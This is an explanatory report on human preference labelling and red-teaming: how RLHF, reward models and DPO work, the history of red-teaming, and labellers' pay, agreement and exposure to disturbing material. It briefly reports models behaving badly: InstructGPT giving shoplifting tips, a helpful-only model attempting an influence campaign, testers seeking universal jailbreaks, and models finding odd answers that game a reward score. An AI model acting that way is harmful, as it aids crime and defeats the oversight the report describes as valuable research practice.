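# Human preference labelling and red-teaming in frontier AI development: the work, its cost, and what happens without it

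## What labelling and red-teaming are, and why they can be left out

AI developers pay people to do human preference labelling and red-teaming on a model, mostly before its release. In preference labelling, people compare two or more of the model's answers to the same request and record which is better, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they preferred. In red-teaming, people try to make the model fail or cause harm, so that the developer can fix the failure before others find it. Both remain current practice. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 5, the *System Card* (2026), lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs for paid outside workers. A developer can still build and sell a capable model without much of this work, because of how such models are made.

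### From base model to assistant

A large language model starts as a base model, which a developer trains on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. The model learns a great deal from this, but it treats a user's request as the start of a document and writes a plausible continuation.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, a base model from OpenAI, "How can I steal from a grocery store without getting caught?" GPT-3 produced more questions of the same sort, including how to get out of paying for a car, how to get away with murder and how to win back an ex-girlfriend. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human judgements, answered the same question with tips, such as choosing a corner of the store that staff watch less closely and bribing an employee. The researchers chose this question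 to show the problem, but they did not select among the answers.

The base model, GPT-3, was not safer than InstructGPT. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a base model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful ones. GPT-3's reply was useless to a thief more or less by accident. If the request had looked like the first lines of a shoplifting guide, the model might well have written the rest. InstructGPT failed because human judgements had taught it to answer questions, but nobody had yet taught it which ones to decline.

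All training after the base model is called post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how it grew from methods for learning from human preferences into a much broader set of techniques. Developers train the model to imitate example answers, which teaches it the question-and-answer format. They also train it on comparisons between answers, which come from preference labelling. For problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, they can use reinforcement learning without asking people which answer they prefer. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing used to train leading models.

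In the comparison stage, a labeller, meaning a person whom a developer or its contractor pays to judge, rank or write answers, typically sees a request with two or more answers and picks one. Each choice is a preference label. It records only that the labeller preferred one answer to the others on offer, so the chosen answer may still be wrong, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. The developer uses a large number of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers by predicting what labellers would prefer. The developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

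OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, defines red-teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The red-teamers may be the company's own staff, outside experts or other AI models. Their findings can lead to more training, filters around the model, new policies or a decision about what to release, after which the red-teamers try again. According to OpenAI, testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, searched its protections against biological misuse for "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past a model's safeguards across a range of requests. OpenAI strengthened the protections in response, and the testers resumed their work.

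### Helpfulness data and harmlessness data

Labellers can prefer an answer because it is more useful or because it is less dangerous. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected the two kinds of judgement separately. For helpfulness data, labellers asked a model for help with ordinary written tasks and chose the better of two replies at each step of the conversation. For harmlessness data, labellers red-teamed the model. They tried to get it to plan a bank robbery or use toxic language, for instance, and at each step they chose the *more* harmful reply, which took the conversation further into bad behaviour. These labellers attacked the model and labelled its answers in the same sitting, so red-teaming and labelling overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest.

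The two goals often conflict, because a model that avoids harm by refusing every request also helps nobody. When Bai and colleagues trained a reward model on one kind of data and tested it on the other, it did much worse than chance, systematically favouring the wrong reply. For example, a reward model trained only on helpfulness data tends to give the higher score to the answer that assists the robbery. Reward models trained on both kinds of data did far better. The team also found the assistant trained only for helpfulness far easier to red-team than the one trained for both goals.

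Helpful-only models have since become a standard research tool. *Constitutional AI* (2022) started from them and added harmlessness in a different way. Anthropic still produces a helpful-only version of its models during training, without safeguards, to test what a model could do if it did not refuse. In a test of whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained version declined. The helpful-only version attempted the work but fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need.

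### Where the two practices came from

Earlier researchers had trained machines on human ratings and rankings, mostly on simpler problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues made the idea work for the larger neural networks of the time, using games and simulated robots. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and said which showed the better behaviour. A typical judgement took three to five seconds. With about an hour of such judgements, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how to write a scoring rule by hand. The system needed human judgements on less than 1% of what it did, because the reward model scored the rest.

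Researchers then applied the method to text, first mainly to summaries and then, with InstructGPT, to instructions of every kind. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT had become the default model for the company's customers, and called this the first use in a product of its alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). ChatGPT followed that November, and Lambert credits RLHF with making its success possible.

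Red-teaming is much older. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to an early nineteenth-century tabletop war game in which blue pieces stood for the Prussian army and red pieces for its enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The US military was formally using the term as early as the 1960s, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). In the 1980s, the National Security Agency brought the practice into computing by having independent evaluators attack classified systems.

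*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended the same treatment for AI, but the term "red-teaming" was slow to spread. Majumdar and colleagues recall that few people in AI without a military or security background knew it when ChatGPT came out. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

AI developers borrowed red-teaming from the military, where red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams mostly test a model that already exists. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes the term's meaning in AI as still fuzzy, and observes that it also offers reassurance, since companies often promote new products as having been red-teamed.

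### What "optional" means

Work on a model is optional, as the term is used here, if a developer can skip it and still train the model, have it score well on capability tests, and sell it. Skipping such work may still be unwise or unlawful. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act now bear on whether it is lawful.

Harmlessness data is optional by this definition, and InstructGPT, which OpenAI sold without harmlessness training, is the clearest early example. During training, Ouyang and colleagues prioritised helpfulness even when a user asked for something harmful, and left the harder design decisions to later work. They suggested that future work could include an adversarial exercise in which labellers would look for the model's worst behaviour and add it to the data. Bai and colleagues described the lack of harmlessness training as perhaps the main difference from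 their own project.

InstructGPT shows that a company could sell a model without training it to refuse, but not that it could sell one with no protection at all. OpenAI chose labellers partly for their skill at spotting harmful text, and asked them to take toxic or biased language into account. It also reviewed customers' applications before they went live, offered content filters and watched for misuse. The evidence is also limited because the market of early 2022 was small and young.

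Capability tests measure things like knowledge, reasoning and programming, so a model loses no marks for answering questions it should decline. Anthropic's internal helpful-only versions also show that a developer has a working model before it adds the safeguards.

Red-teaming is even more clearly optional. Attacking a model shows how it fails but does not by itself change it. A developer that skips red-teaming still has the same product with the same failures, but knows less about them.

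Labelling for helpfulness is different, because customers notice when it is missing. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then rambled on about the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. A model with full post-training answered in two sentences. Few people would pay for the first kind of reply. Labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, even when the InstructGPT version had a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A developer with no interest in safety would still want this training because it makes a model easier to sell.

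The product needs a model that people find helpful, but the judgements used to train it need not all come from people. Lambert reports that many new teams leave out human data and instead use AI feedback (preference labels from a model) or reward models that others have already built.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also overlap commercially. A business that puts a chatbot in front of its customers does not want it to insult them, so developers have a commercial reason to provide some harmlessness. That incentive is probably weakest where the harm falls on someone who neither uses nor buys the model, like the grocery store in the example above. Bai and colleagues argued that there is little reason to release a model without alignment training, since trained models are easier to use and large ones mostly do better on tests. That argument is persuasive for helpfulness and harmlessness training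 combined, but InstructGPT suggests that helpfulness training alone was enough to make a product.

### Three things that "skipped" can mean

A chatbot may give a user dangerous instructions because its developer never did the safety work, did it badly, or did it and ignored the results. The failure looks the same to the user in each case, and people call all three "skipping", but the remedies differ. More money may help a developer that could not afford labellers, but it will do little for one that doesn't read its red team's report.

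In the simplest case, the developer doesn't do the work. InstructGPT, for example, had no harmlessness training. OpenAI's researchers said openly what they had left out and why, but outsiders can't usually count on developers to disclose this.

Work done badly is harder to notice than work left out, because the developer has paid for it and has data to show. Lambert writes that buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches of preference labels than of later ones because of poor quality, and that subtle biases, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, pass easily from the labels into the model. Bai and colleagues realised that, because their red-teaming labellers always chose the worse reply, the data explored bad behaviour thoroughly but was probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour. Most red-teaming is in English only, Majumdar and colleagues note, and much of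 it tests the model alone and overlooks the product around it.

A developer can also red-team its model competently and then ignore the findings. Majumdar and colleagues say a proper response involves tracking each problem, ranking problems by risk, fixing them, and checking that the fixes have not created new ones. Without this, they argue, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". They also accept that an organisation need not fix every risk its red team identifies. An unfixed flaw therefore does not prove neglect, and an outsider would have to know whether anyone with the power to change or delay the product had considered it. Without revealing this, a company can usually still say truthfully that red-teamers tested the model before release.

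## The people who do the work and the quality of their judgements

AI developers buy much of their labelling, and some of their red-teaming, from data vendors such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit labellers and sell their work. Several parties handle a label before it reaches the model, and the labeller often doesn't know whose model it will train.

### From the developer to the labeller and back

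A project usually starts with a weakness in a model. Suppose users complain that a chatbot flatters them. The developer asks a vendor for people to compare or criticise the chatbot's replies, and supplies instructions on what counts as flattery. OpenAI has run a similar project. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that hundreds of contractors were rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies to real users, partly to make it less sycophantic and to stop it presenting itself as a person. The contractors may read whole conversations. They don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal information first, but it acknowledged that sensitive details can get through.

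The vendor then has to find the people. Mercor's applicants talk on camera to an AI interviewer, and those who get an offer sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software on their computers. Some developers also test applicants' judgement. When OpenAI chose labellers for InstructGPT, it compared applicants' answers with its researchers', and Coyne notes that agreement below 75% counted against an applicant. OpenAI also graded their replies to sensitive requests. Anthropic, by contrast, did not filter labellers by agreement for its 2022 data. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few whose work was very poor.

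New labellers get written instructions and often a channel for questions. OpenAI's researchers wrote the InstructGPT guide and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. In the simplest tasks, labellers compare two answers, though some projects ask them to score a single answer. Much of the newer work takes longer. A labeller may spend several hours on one task, writing a request that the model can't handle, then an ideal answer to it, then a checklist, known as a rubric, of what any good answer should contain.

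Other contractors review the finished work, and the vendor sends it to the developer in batches. The developer trains on a batch and checks the effect on the model while the labellers wait. It may then want more of the same, something slightly different, or nothing. Vendors pay by the hour or by the task. Mercor's software tracks hourly work to the second, and workers can lose pay for time it classes as unproductive.

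Few labellers see beyond their own stage of the work. Vendors give projects code names, refer to the developer as "the client", and allow workers to describe their work only in general terms. This secrecy protects the developer's plans, but it also makes it hard for labellers to prove their experience to the next employer, and therefore harder to ask for higher pay.

### From general labellers to hired professionals

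Low-paid general workers still do a lot of data work. Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who interviewed workers from 30 countries, found that labellers are generally between 18 and 30, earn little for their level of education and mostly live in low-wage countries, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). But as models improve, general labellers become less useful for some tasks. If two answers to a chemistry question sound plausible, only someone who knows chemistry can say which is right. In 2025 Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, offered $30 to $50 an hour for specialists in biology, the Malay language or coding in Spanish.

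AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily tally of vacancies, counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate on 4 December 2026. Among roles open to US residents, the median for red-teaming and safety work was $90 an hour, the same as for mathematics and science. Pay for apparently similar work varied widely between vendors. The median for red-teaming was $50 at Mercor and $150 at AfterQuery. In law, medicine and finance, medians ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Some of that spread must reflect differences in the expertise required, since "law, medicine and finance" covers both surgeons and bookkeepers.

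An advertised rate also doesn't show how many hours a person gets. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Mercor managed over 30,000 contractors and paid them over $1.5 million a day. That averages roughly $50 per contractor per day, or one hour's work at $50 an hour. Many contractors must therefore have worked very little on a typical day, or not at all. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes professional rates of $150 an hour or more, but also calls the work precarious.

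Nobody seems to have a good count of the whole workforce. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 contributors with degrees. Projects for OpenAI can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Adding up such figures would count people twice, because many register with several vendors to keep work coming in.

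### Pay, waiting and cancelled projects

The technology workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15 at length for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. Respondents reported a median wage of $15 an hour and a median of 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food assistance and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Only 23% had health insurance from their employer.

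Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks to appear, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes about $11.75 an hour.

The survey's sample is small, and its organisers campaign on behalf of these workers. It also covers data work in general, including rating Google's search results, so $15 is not the going rate for preference labelling. Still, the gap between $15 and the advertised $90 is large enough that both kinds of job probably exist. The survey also gives reason not to assume that job boards describe the typical worker.

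Projects can end without notice. In 2025 Mercor ran a project for Meta in which contractors' tasks included ranking the performance of several models. Workers had heard that it would last until the end of the year, but Mercor ended it in early November. It then invited thousands of them to join a project that they found was the same job under another name, at $16 an hour instead of $21. The new rate was below California's minimum wage. Business Insider reported Mercor's reply that it tells people throughout that this is "temporary, project-based work".

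As Mercor says, the stops and starts come partly from the developers. A developer often doesn't know what data it needs until it has tried the previous batch, and it gives its vendors little warning. But the vendors hire labellers as independent contractors, who in the US have no general right to overtime, paid leave or unemployment benefits. Keeping more labellers than it needs costs a vendor almost nothing, so the labellers bear most of the cost of a cancelled project. Workers have brought class actions against Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, arguing that the companies control them too closely to call them contractors.

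Outside the US, workers are often paid by the task, and the sums can be tiny. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia, told AFP in a report carried by Dawn that she works for five platforms and earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task. At 25 cents, she would need to finish a task every minute to make $15 an hour. According to the same report, Remotasks, another Scale AI subsidiary, pays around one cent for tasks that can take hours. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, likened the pay there to "modern slavery". Scale AI said that its pay bands are clear and that its hourly rates equal or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates. These accounts are very hard to reconcile, and settling the matter would require records of how long the tasks take.

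Many workers nonetheless want this work. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that they value its flexibility and accessibility, and some professionals describe the tasks as fun. One playwright was making $10,000 a month. The Data Labelers Association, which had about 800 members in late 2025, campaigns for better pay, mental health services, better benefits and an end to the harshest confidentiality agreements. These demands concern the terms of the job more than the labelling itself. But some workers object to the work's purpose. In the US survey, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own.

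### Disturbing material

To collect harmlessness data, someone has to read harmful text, and often someone has to write it. The best-known example is in Kenya, at the Nairobi offices of Sama, a San Francisco company whose clients have included OpenAI and Meta. In the early 2020s, OpenAI used Sama's staff to read and classify descriptions of violence and sexual abuse. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that Sama has since faced repeated lawsuits over low pay and over the post-traumatic stress disorder that many of its workers developed from graphic content.

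Similar work continues in Kenya. Michael Geoffrey Asia told Koebler that he spent eight hours a day watching pornography and annotating every frame for a data labelling company. He then worked a second job writing sexual messages to strangers on behalf of supposed AI companions. After some months he had insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder and had lost all sexual feeling. Kanyugi described spending days looking at crime scenes and outlining the wounds of the dead, with no mental health support.

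Neither of them was comparing chatbot answers, so their experience is indirect evidence about preference labelling. It is also testimony from people who now lead a workers' organisation. The Data Workers' Inquiry, which published Asia's account, deliberately relies on testimony. It has had 19 data workers in six countries, from Venezuela to Germany, research their workplaces with their colleagues. Such accounts are good at revealing harms that a survey designed by outsiders might not ask about, but they can't show what share of labellers suffer them.

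Court cases in the US involve work closer to making a chatbot safe. Workers suing Scale AI gave examples of topics they had to discuss with a chatbot, including "How to commit suicide?" and "How to poison a person?" Developers need someone to ask such questions to find out how their models respond. The workers allege that Scale AI exposed people to this material without adequate safeguards. The company declined to discuss the cases, but said that it always warns workers in advance, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. The right to stop gives less protection to workers who depend on the income and fear that stopping will mean less work.

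Red-teaming may well be harder on people than labelling in one respect. Labellers read what they are shown, while red-teamers have to think of a harm, put it into words and keep trying until the model produces harmful output, so doing the job well means eliciting the worst material. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* compares red-teamers with content moderators, who remove violent and sexual posts from social media, and calls for research into the psychological effects before companies repeat the mistakes they made with moderation.

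### How often labellers agree

Two people choosing between two answers at random would agree half the time. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and labellers agreed about 63% of the time in the company's 2022 data, and called this agreement rather poor. The InstructGPT labellers, whom OpenAI had screened partly for agreement, agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Suppose that one answer in every pair is better, and that each person independently picks it with probability *p*. Two people agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If *p* is 0.75, they agree 62.5% of the time (0.5625 + 0.0625). So we would expect agreement of about 63% from people who are each right about three times in four.

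However, agreement would also be 63% if everybody picked the same, clearly better answer on 26% of the pairs, and had no real view on the other 74% and chose at random. They would agree on all of the clear pairs and half of the rest. Most of the data would then have no hidden right answer to recover. A developer can't tell from the agreement rate alone which situation it is in.

The usual remedy for unreliable labels is to collect several for each comparison and take the majority. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, the majority of three is right 78% of the time, since all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441. With five labellers, the majority is right 84% of the time.

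| Labels per comparison | Cost | Each labeller right 60% of the time | Right 70% | Right 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 3× | 65% | 78% | 90% |
| 5 | 5× | 68% | 84% | 94% |

Extra labels are an expensive way to improve accuracy. If each labeller is right 70% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 78% of the time at triple the cost, and two more labels add only about five points. Extra labels also help least on hard comparisons, where developers need them most, because each labeller does little better than chance. If most labellers make the same mistake, a majority vote lowers accuracy. For example, when only 40% of labellers see that the longer answer is wrong, a panel of five will get it right 32% of the time.

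A developer with money for 3,000 labels could instead put one label on each of 3,000 comparisons. More of the labels would be wrong, but the reward model would be trained on three times as many situations, and random mistakes partly cancel out in training. Bai and colleagues took roughly this approach, hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give a return comparable to that of a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

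### Error, disagreement and having no view

Majority voting treats every minority vote as a mistake. That is sensible if the labeller misread the question or clicked too fast, but much less so if people want different things. Suppose 70% of users prefer a blunt answer and 30% a gentle one, and each labeller reports an honest preference. A panel of five will choose the blunt answer 84% of the time, as in the table, but the result is no more accurate and the minority preference is harder to see. If labellers have no preference and choose at random, a majority of five votes is no better than a single vote.

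One way to tell these cases apart is to ask the same person twice. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two existing datasets for near-identical items that one person had scored more than once. People scored models' replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of requests in PluriHarms, both out of 100. The scores differed by 15 points or more, which the researchers counted as inconsistent, in 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

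For 44 of the inconsistent cases in PRISM, the request, the reply and the model were exactly the same both times. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these by probable cause:

- In 25 cases they concluded that the person had no opinion to report. One labeller met a routine greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100.
- In 14 cases the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model can look balanced or evasive, and one labeller gave it 87 and 54.
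- Four cases looked like confusion or careless reading. A reply that merely repeated the user's words got 47 once and 1 another time.
- The last case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

Carelessness appears to be a minor cause of the inconsistencies, though this finding depends on how the researchers interpreted each case. Someone who gives a greeting 10 points and later 100 may not be paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and perform consistently on clear items. The percentages cover only cases already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that over half of all labels are empty.

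Wording strongly affected judgements of harm. One labeller gave a rating of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Three pairs is a small sample, but a reward model trained on such ratings could easily learn to treat one phrasing as dangerous and another as fine.

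Inconsistent labellers also rated requests about 13 points less harmful, on average, than consistent labellers did, and leaving out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This one-sided difference matters for the arithmetic above, which assumes that errors are independent and fall on both sides. Consistent labellers aren't necessarily right, though, and the researchers leave open whether a reward model trained without the inconsistent ones would be any better. Personal characteristics were poor predictors of inconsistency, so a vendor couldn't screen for it with a questionnaire, but it could repeat a small share of the items and see whose answers changed.

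All this concerns scores for single items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing between two answers side by side is sometimes easier. Most people probably do have a stable preference when one answer is plainly better. They are more likely to lack one on matters such as political neutrality, emotional support or harm, which harmlessness data is supposed to cover.

Repeating items won't reveal disagreements between labellers who are each consistent. One labeller may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean comforting. Better instructions could fix that. But if the two agree on what the word means and care about different things, rewriting the instructions won't resolve the disagreement, and the developer has to decide whose view to follow.

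### Labels that come from AI

Some of the work that developers pay humans to do may be done by AI. Cox spoke to three contractors on projects for OpenAI, two of whom said that people had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One of the contractors had used AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Another said it happened "all the time". Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts strictly prohibit using AI to do the work and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

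These accounts come from a few people and don't establish how many labels are affected. Catching labellers who use AI is also difficult. Under the internal rules, reviewers should not rely on AI detection tools, which are described as unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead. They look for repetitive words, certain punctuation habits and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell labellers which signs gave them away, because that would help labellers hide their AI use. Most of these signs appear only in written work, so when a labeller just chooses between two answers, reviewers have little to check except the time taken.

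AI feedback can be good training data when a developer chooses to use it, but when labellers paste comparisons into a chatbot, the developer unknowingly pays a person's wage for it. If several labellers paste the same comparison into the same chatbot, they will also tend to make the same mistake. A majority of five may then be worth little more than a single vote, even though the labellers' agreement would look excellent.

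Time pressure makes the temptation stronger. One worker, whose time allowance for a task fell in stages from eight hours to three and a half, turned off the monitoring software and asked two chatbots for help. In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for, and more than half of those who worked to a target time felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. Workers with a grievance have a reason to give such answers, but a buyer of labels should care about these complaints even if the buyer has no interest in the workers' welfare.

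A few labellers deliberately give bad ratings. Another contractor told Cox about either choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. The simple model used above supports that doubt. If labellers are right 70% of the time and one in a hundred reverses every choice, overall accuracy falls to 69.6%. The danger would be greater on a small project that only a few specialists were qualified to do.

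### Whose judgement a label records

What counts as a bad label depends on what the developer wanted from the labeller. Coyne separates three possibilities.

A label can be an extension of the developer's own judgement. The developer can't read a hundred thousand answers, so it hires people to decide as it would have decided, and it has good reason to overrule them when they don't. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" as researchers. On this view, it makes sense to test applicants against the researchers' answers and reject those who disagree.

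A label can also be *evidence* about something the developer doesn't know. If that is a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, the developer should hire people with the relevant knowledge. If it is a community's opinion, such as whether people find a word offensive, the developer needs a sample that resembles the community, and disagreement within the sample is part of the answer. Coyne places Bai and colleagues here because they let labellers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" largely as they saw fit.

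Finally, a label can be an exercise of *authority*. Labellers then have a say because of whom they represent, much as jurors do, and the developer should follow their decision even if it disagrees. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". A single labeller has no such standing. The group would have to be a random or representative selection of the public, and the developer would have to agree to be bound by it. Coyne argues that a company can be subject to people it hires and instructs, since governments do something similar when they set up independent agencies and keep at arm's length from them.

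Different people would suit the job under each of these views. The increased hiring of professionals fits the idea of labels as evidence about facts, since a vendor that pays a doctor $180 an hour is presumably buying medical knowledge that the developer lacks. Project Lily looks more like extension, since OpenAI had already decided that it wanted ChatGPT to be less flattering and needed people to apply that policy. Very little in the labour chain fits authority, because vendors recruit whoever answers the advertisement and passes the screening, which is not how people would choose a legislature.

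Coyne advises splitting up the work. A developer may reasonably settle its chatbot's tone itself, but it should ask experts about medication, a representative sample about offensiveness, and the public about how a model should handle political controversy. This is sensible, but it would make labelling more expensive, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each set of labels when they conflict. Coyne replies that developers already make that choice implicitly whenever they train a single reward model.

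Mixing the roles causes practical problems. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A conscientious labeller could take "harmless" to mean harmless by OpenAI's standards, the public's or their own, and if colleagues took it differently, their labels would conflict even though nobody had made a mistake. Coyne suggests this may partly explain the field's low agreement rates, which is plausible but still needs testing.

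Whether labellers are treated as experts or as representatives of the public also affects who is responsible for the result. A developer can say that it trusted its experts or deferred to a representative public, and either defence shifts some of the responsibility away from the company. Coyne warns that this would be a kind of laundering if the developer had written the rules, removed the people who disagreed and made the final decisions. In that case the labels mostly record the developer's own judgement, and the developer is responsible for the harm when that judgement is wrong.

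## How human comparisons shape a model's behaviour

A preference label affects a model only after the developer combines it with thousands of others and trains on the result. The best-known way to do this is RLHF, which made InstructGPT far more useful than GPT-3. But RLHF can also train a model to repeat slight but consistent mistakes in labellers' judgement.

### From requests to comparisons

Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. OpenAI documented InstructGPT in unusual detail, so it is still a good example of the steps.

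OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers through Scale AI and the freelancing site Upwork. Most of the requests used in training came from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model on a test page, where OpenAI notified them that it might train on what they typed. For the very first version, labellers made up the requests, because people seldom gave GPT-3 plain instructions. Labellers also wrote good answers to some of the requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This stage used about 13,000 requests and produced the starting model for the later stages.

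A language model chooses its words partly by chance, so it can answer the same request in many ways. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst for each of about 33,000 requests. Ranking saves effort because ranking four answers produces six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36 (9 × 8 ÷ 2). The whole set therefore held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

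These comparisons were not independent, because each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, meaning it fitted the answers in the data too closely and did worse on new ones. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one request as a single training example.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model that the developer has altered to produce a number, the score *r*, instead of text. The Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns the scores of two answers into a prediction of which one a labeller will choose:

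P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

If the two scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 73%, and if A scores 2 points more, it is 88%. The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

The reward model's scores are meaningless before training. For each labelled pair, the developer calculates the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's choice, then adjusts the reward model to reduce the negative logarithm of that probability, which is called the loss. Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, and the higher loss leads to a larger correction.

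Over many labels, the gap between the reward model's scores for two answers comes to match how often people choose each one. If 70% of labellers choose A over B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. The gap is the same whether the other 30% misread the question or preferred B, so the scores don't distinguish error from disagreement.

A single score also forces all answers into one order. If A beats B by 1 point and B beats C by 1 point, A must beat C by 2. But labellers may prefer C to A, perhaps because they notice tone in one pair and accuracy in another, and then no set of scores can fit all three choices. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* notes that complex preferences can be circular in this way, and that the score also has to cover helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, along with whatever the labelling screen nudged people towards.

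Reward models are only moderately accurate. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of the labellers it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other labellers about 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about as often, so there wasn't much room to do better.

### Training against the score

The reward model then scores answers in place of the labellers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the starting model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI did this with about 31,000 requests and no new labels.

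The scores are trustworthy only for answers that resemble the ones labellers compared. With enough training, a model can find odd answers that score very well and that no labeller would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a request *x* and an answer *y*, training tries to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

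Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training writes that answer, π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the starting model would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model would give a certain answer once in a thousand tries and the new model gives it once in a hundred. The ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.5 the penalty is about 1.15 points. The answer's score has to be that much higher to offset the penalty.

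Ouyang and colleagues found that this training made the model worse at some standard language tests, including translation from French. They added a third term to the objective, which rewarded the model for predicting ordinary text, as its original training had. This removed most of the losses, and labellers liked the answers just as much.

Labellers preferred the answers of the biggest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time. They still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. When a task required the model to use only the information in a given text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. Labellers whose judgements had not been used in training preferred InstructGPT about as often. However, InstructGPT did not do significantly better than GPT-3 on tests of bias.

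Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is a variant that needs no separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical property of the objective above. For any set of scores, the model that does best on that objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*) / β). The developer can turn this round and work out the scores from the model's own probabilities:

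*r*(A) − *r*(B) = β × [log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))]

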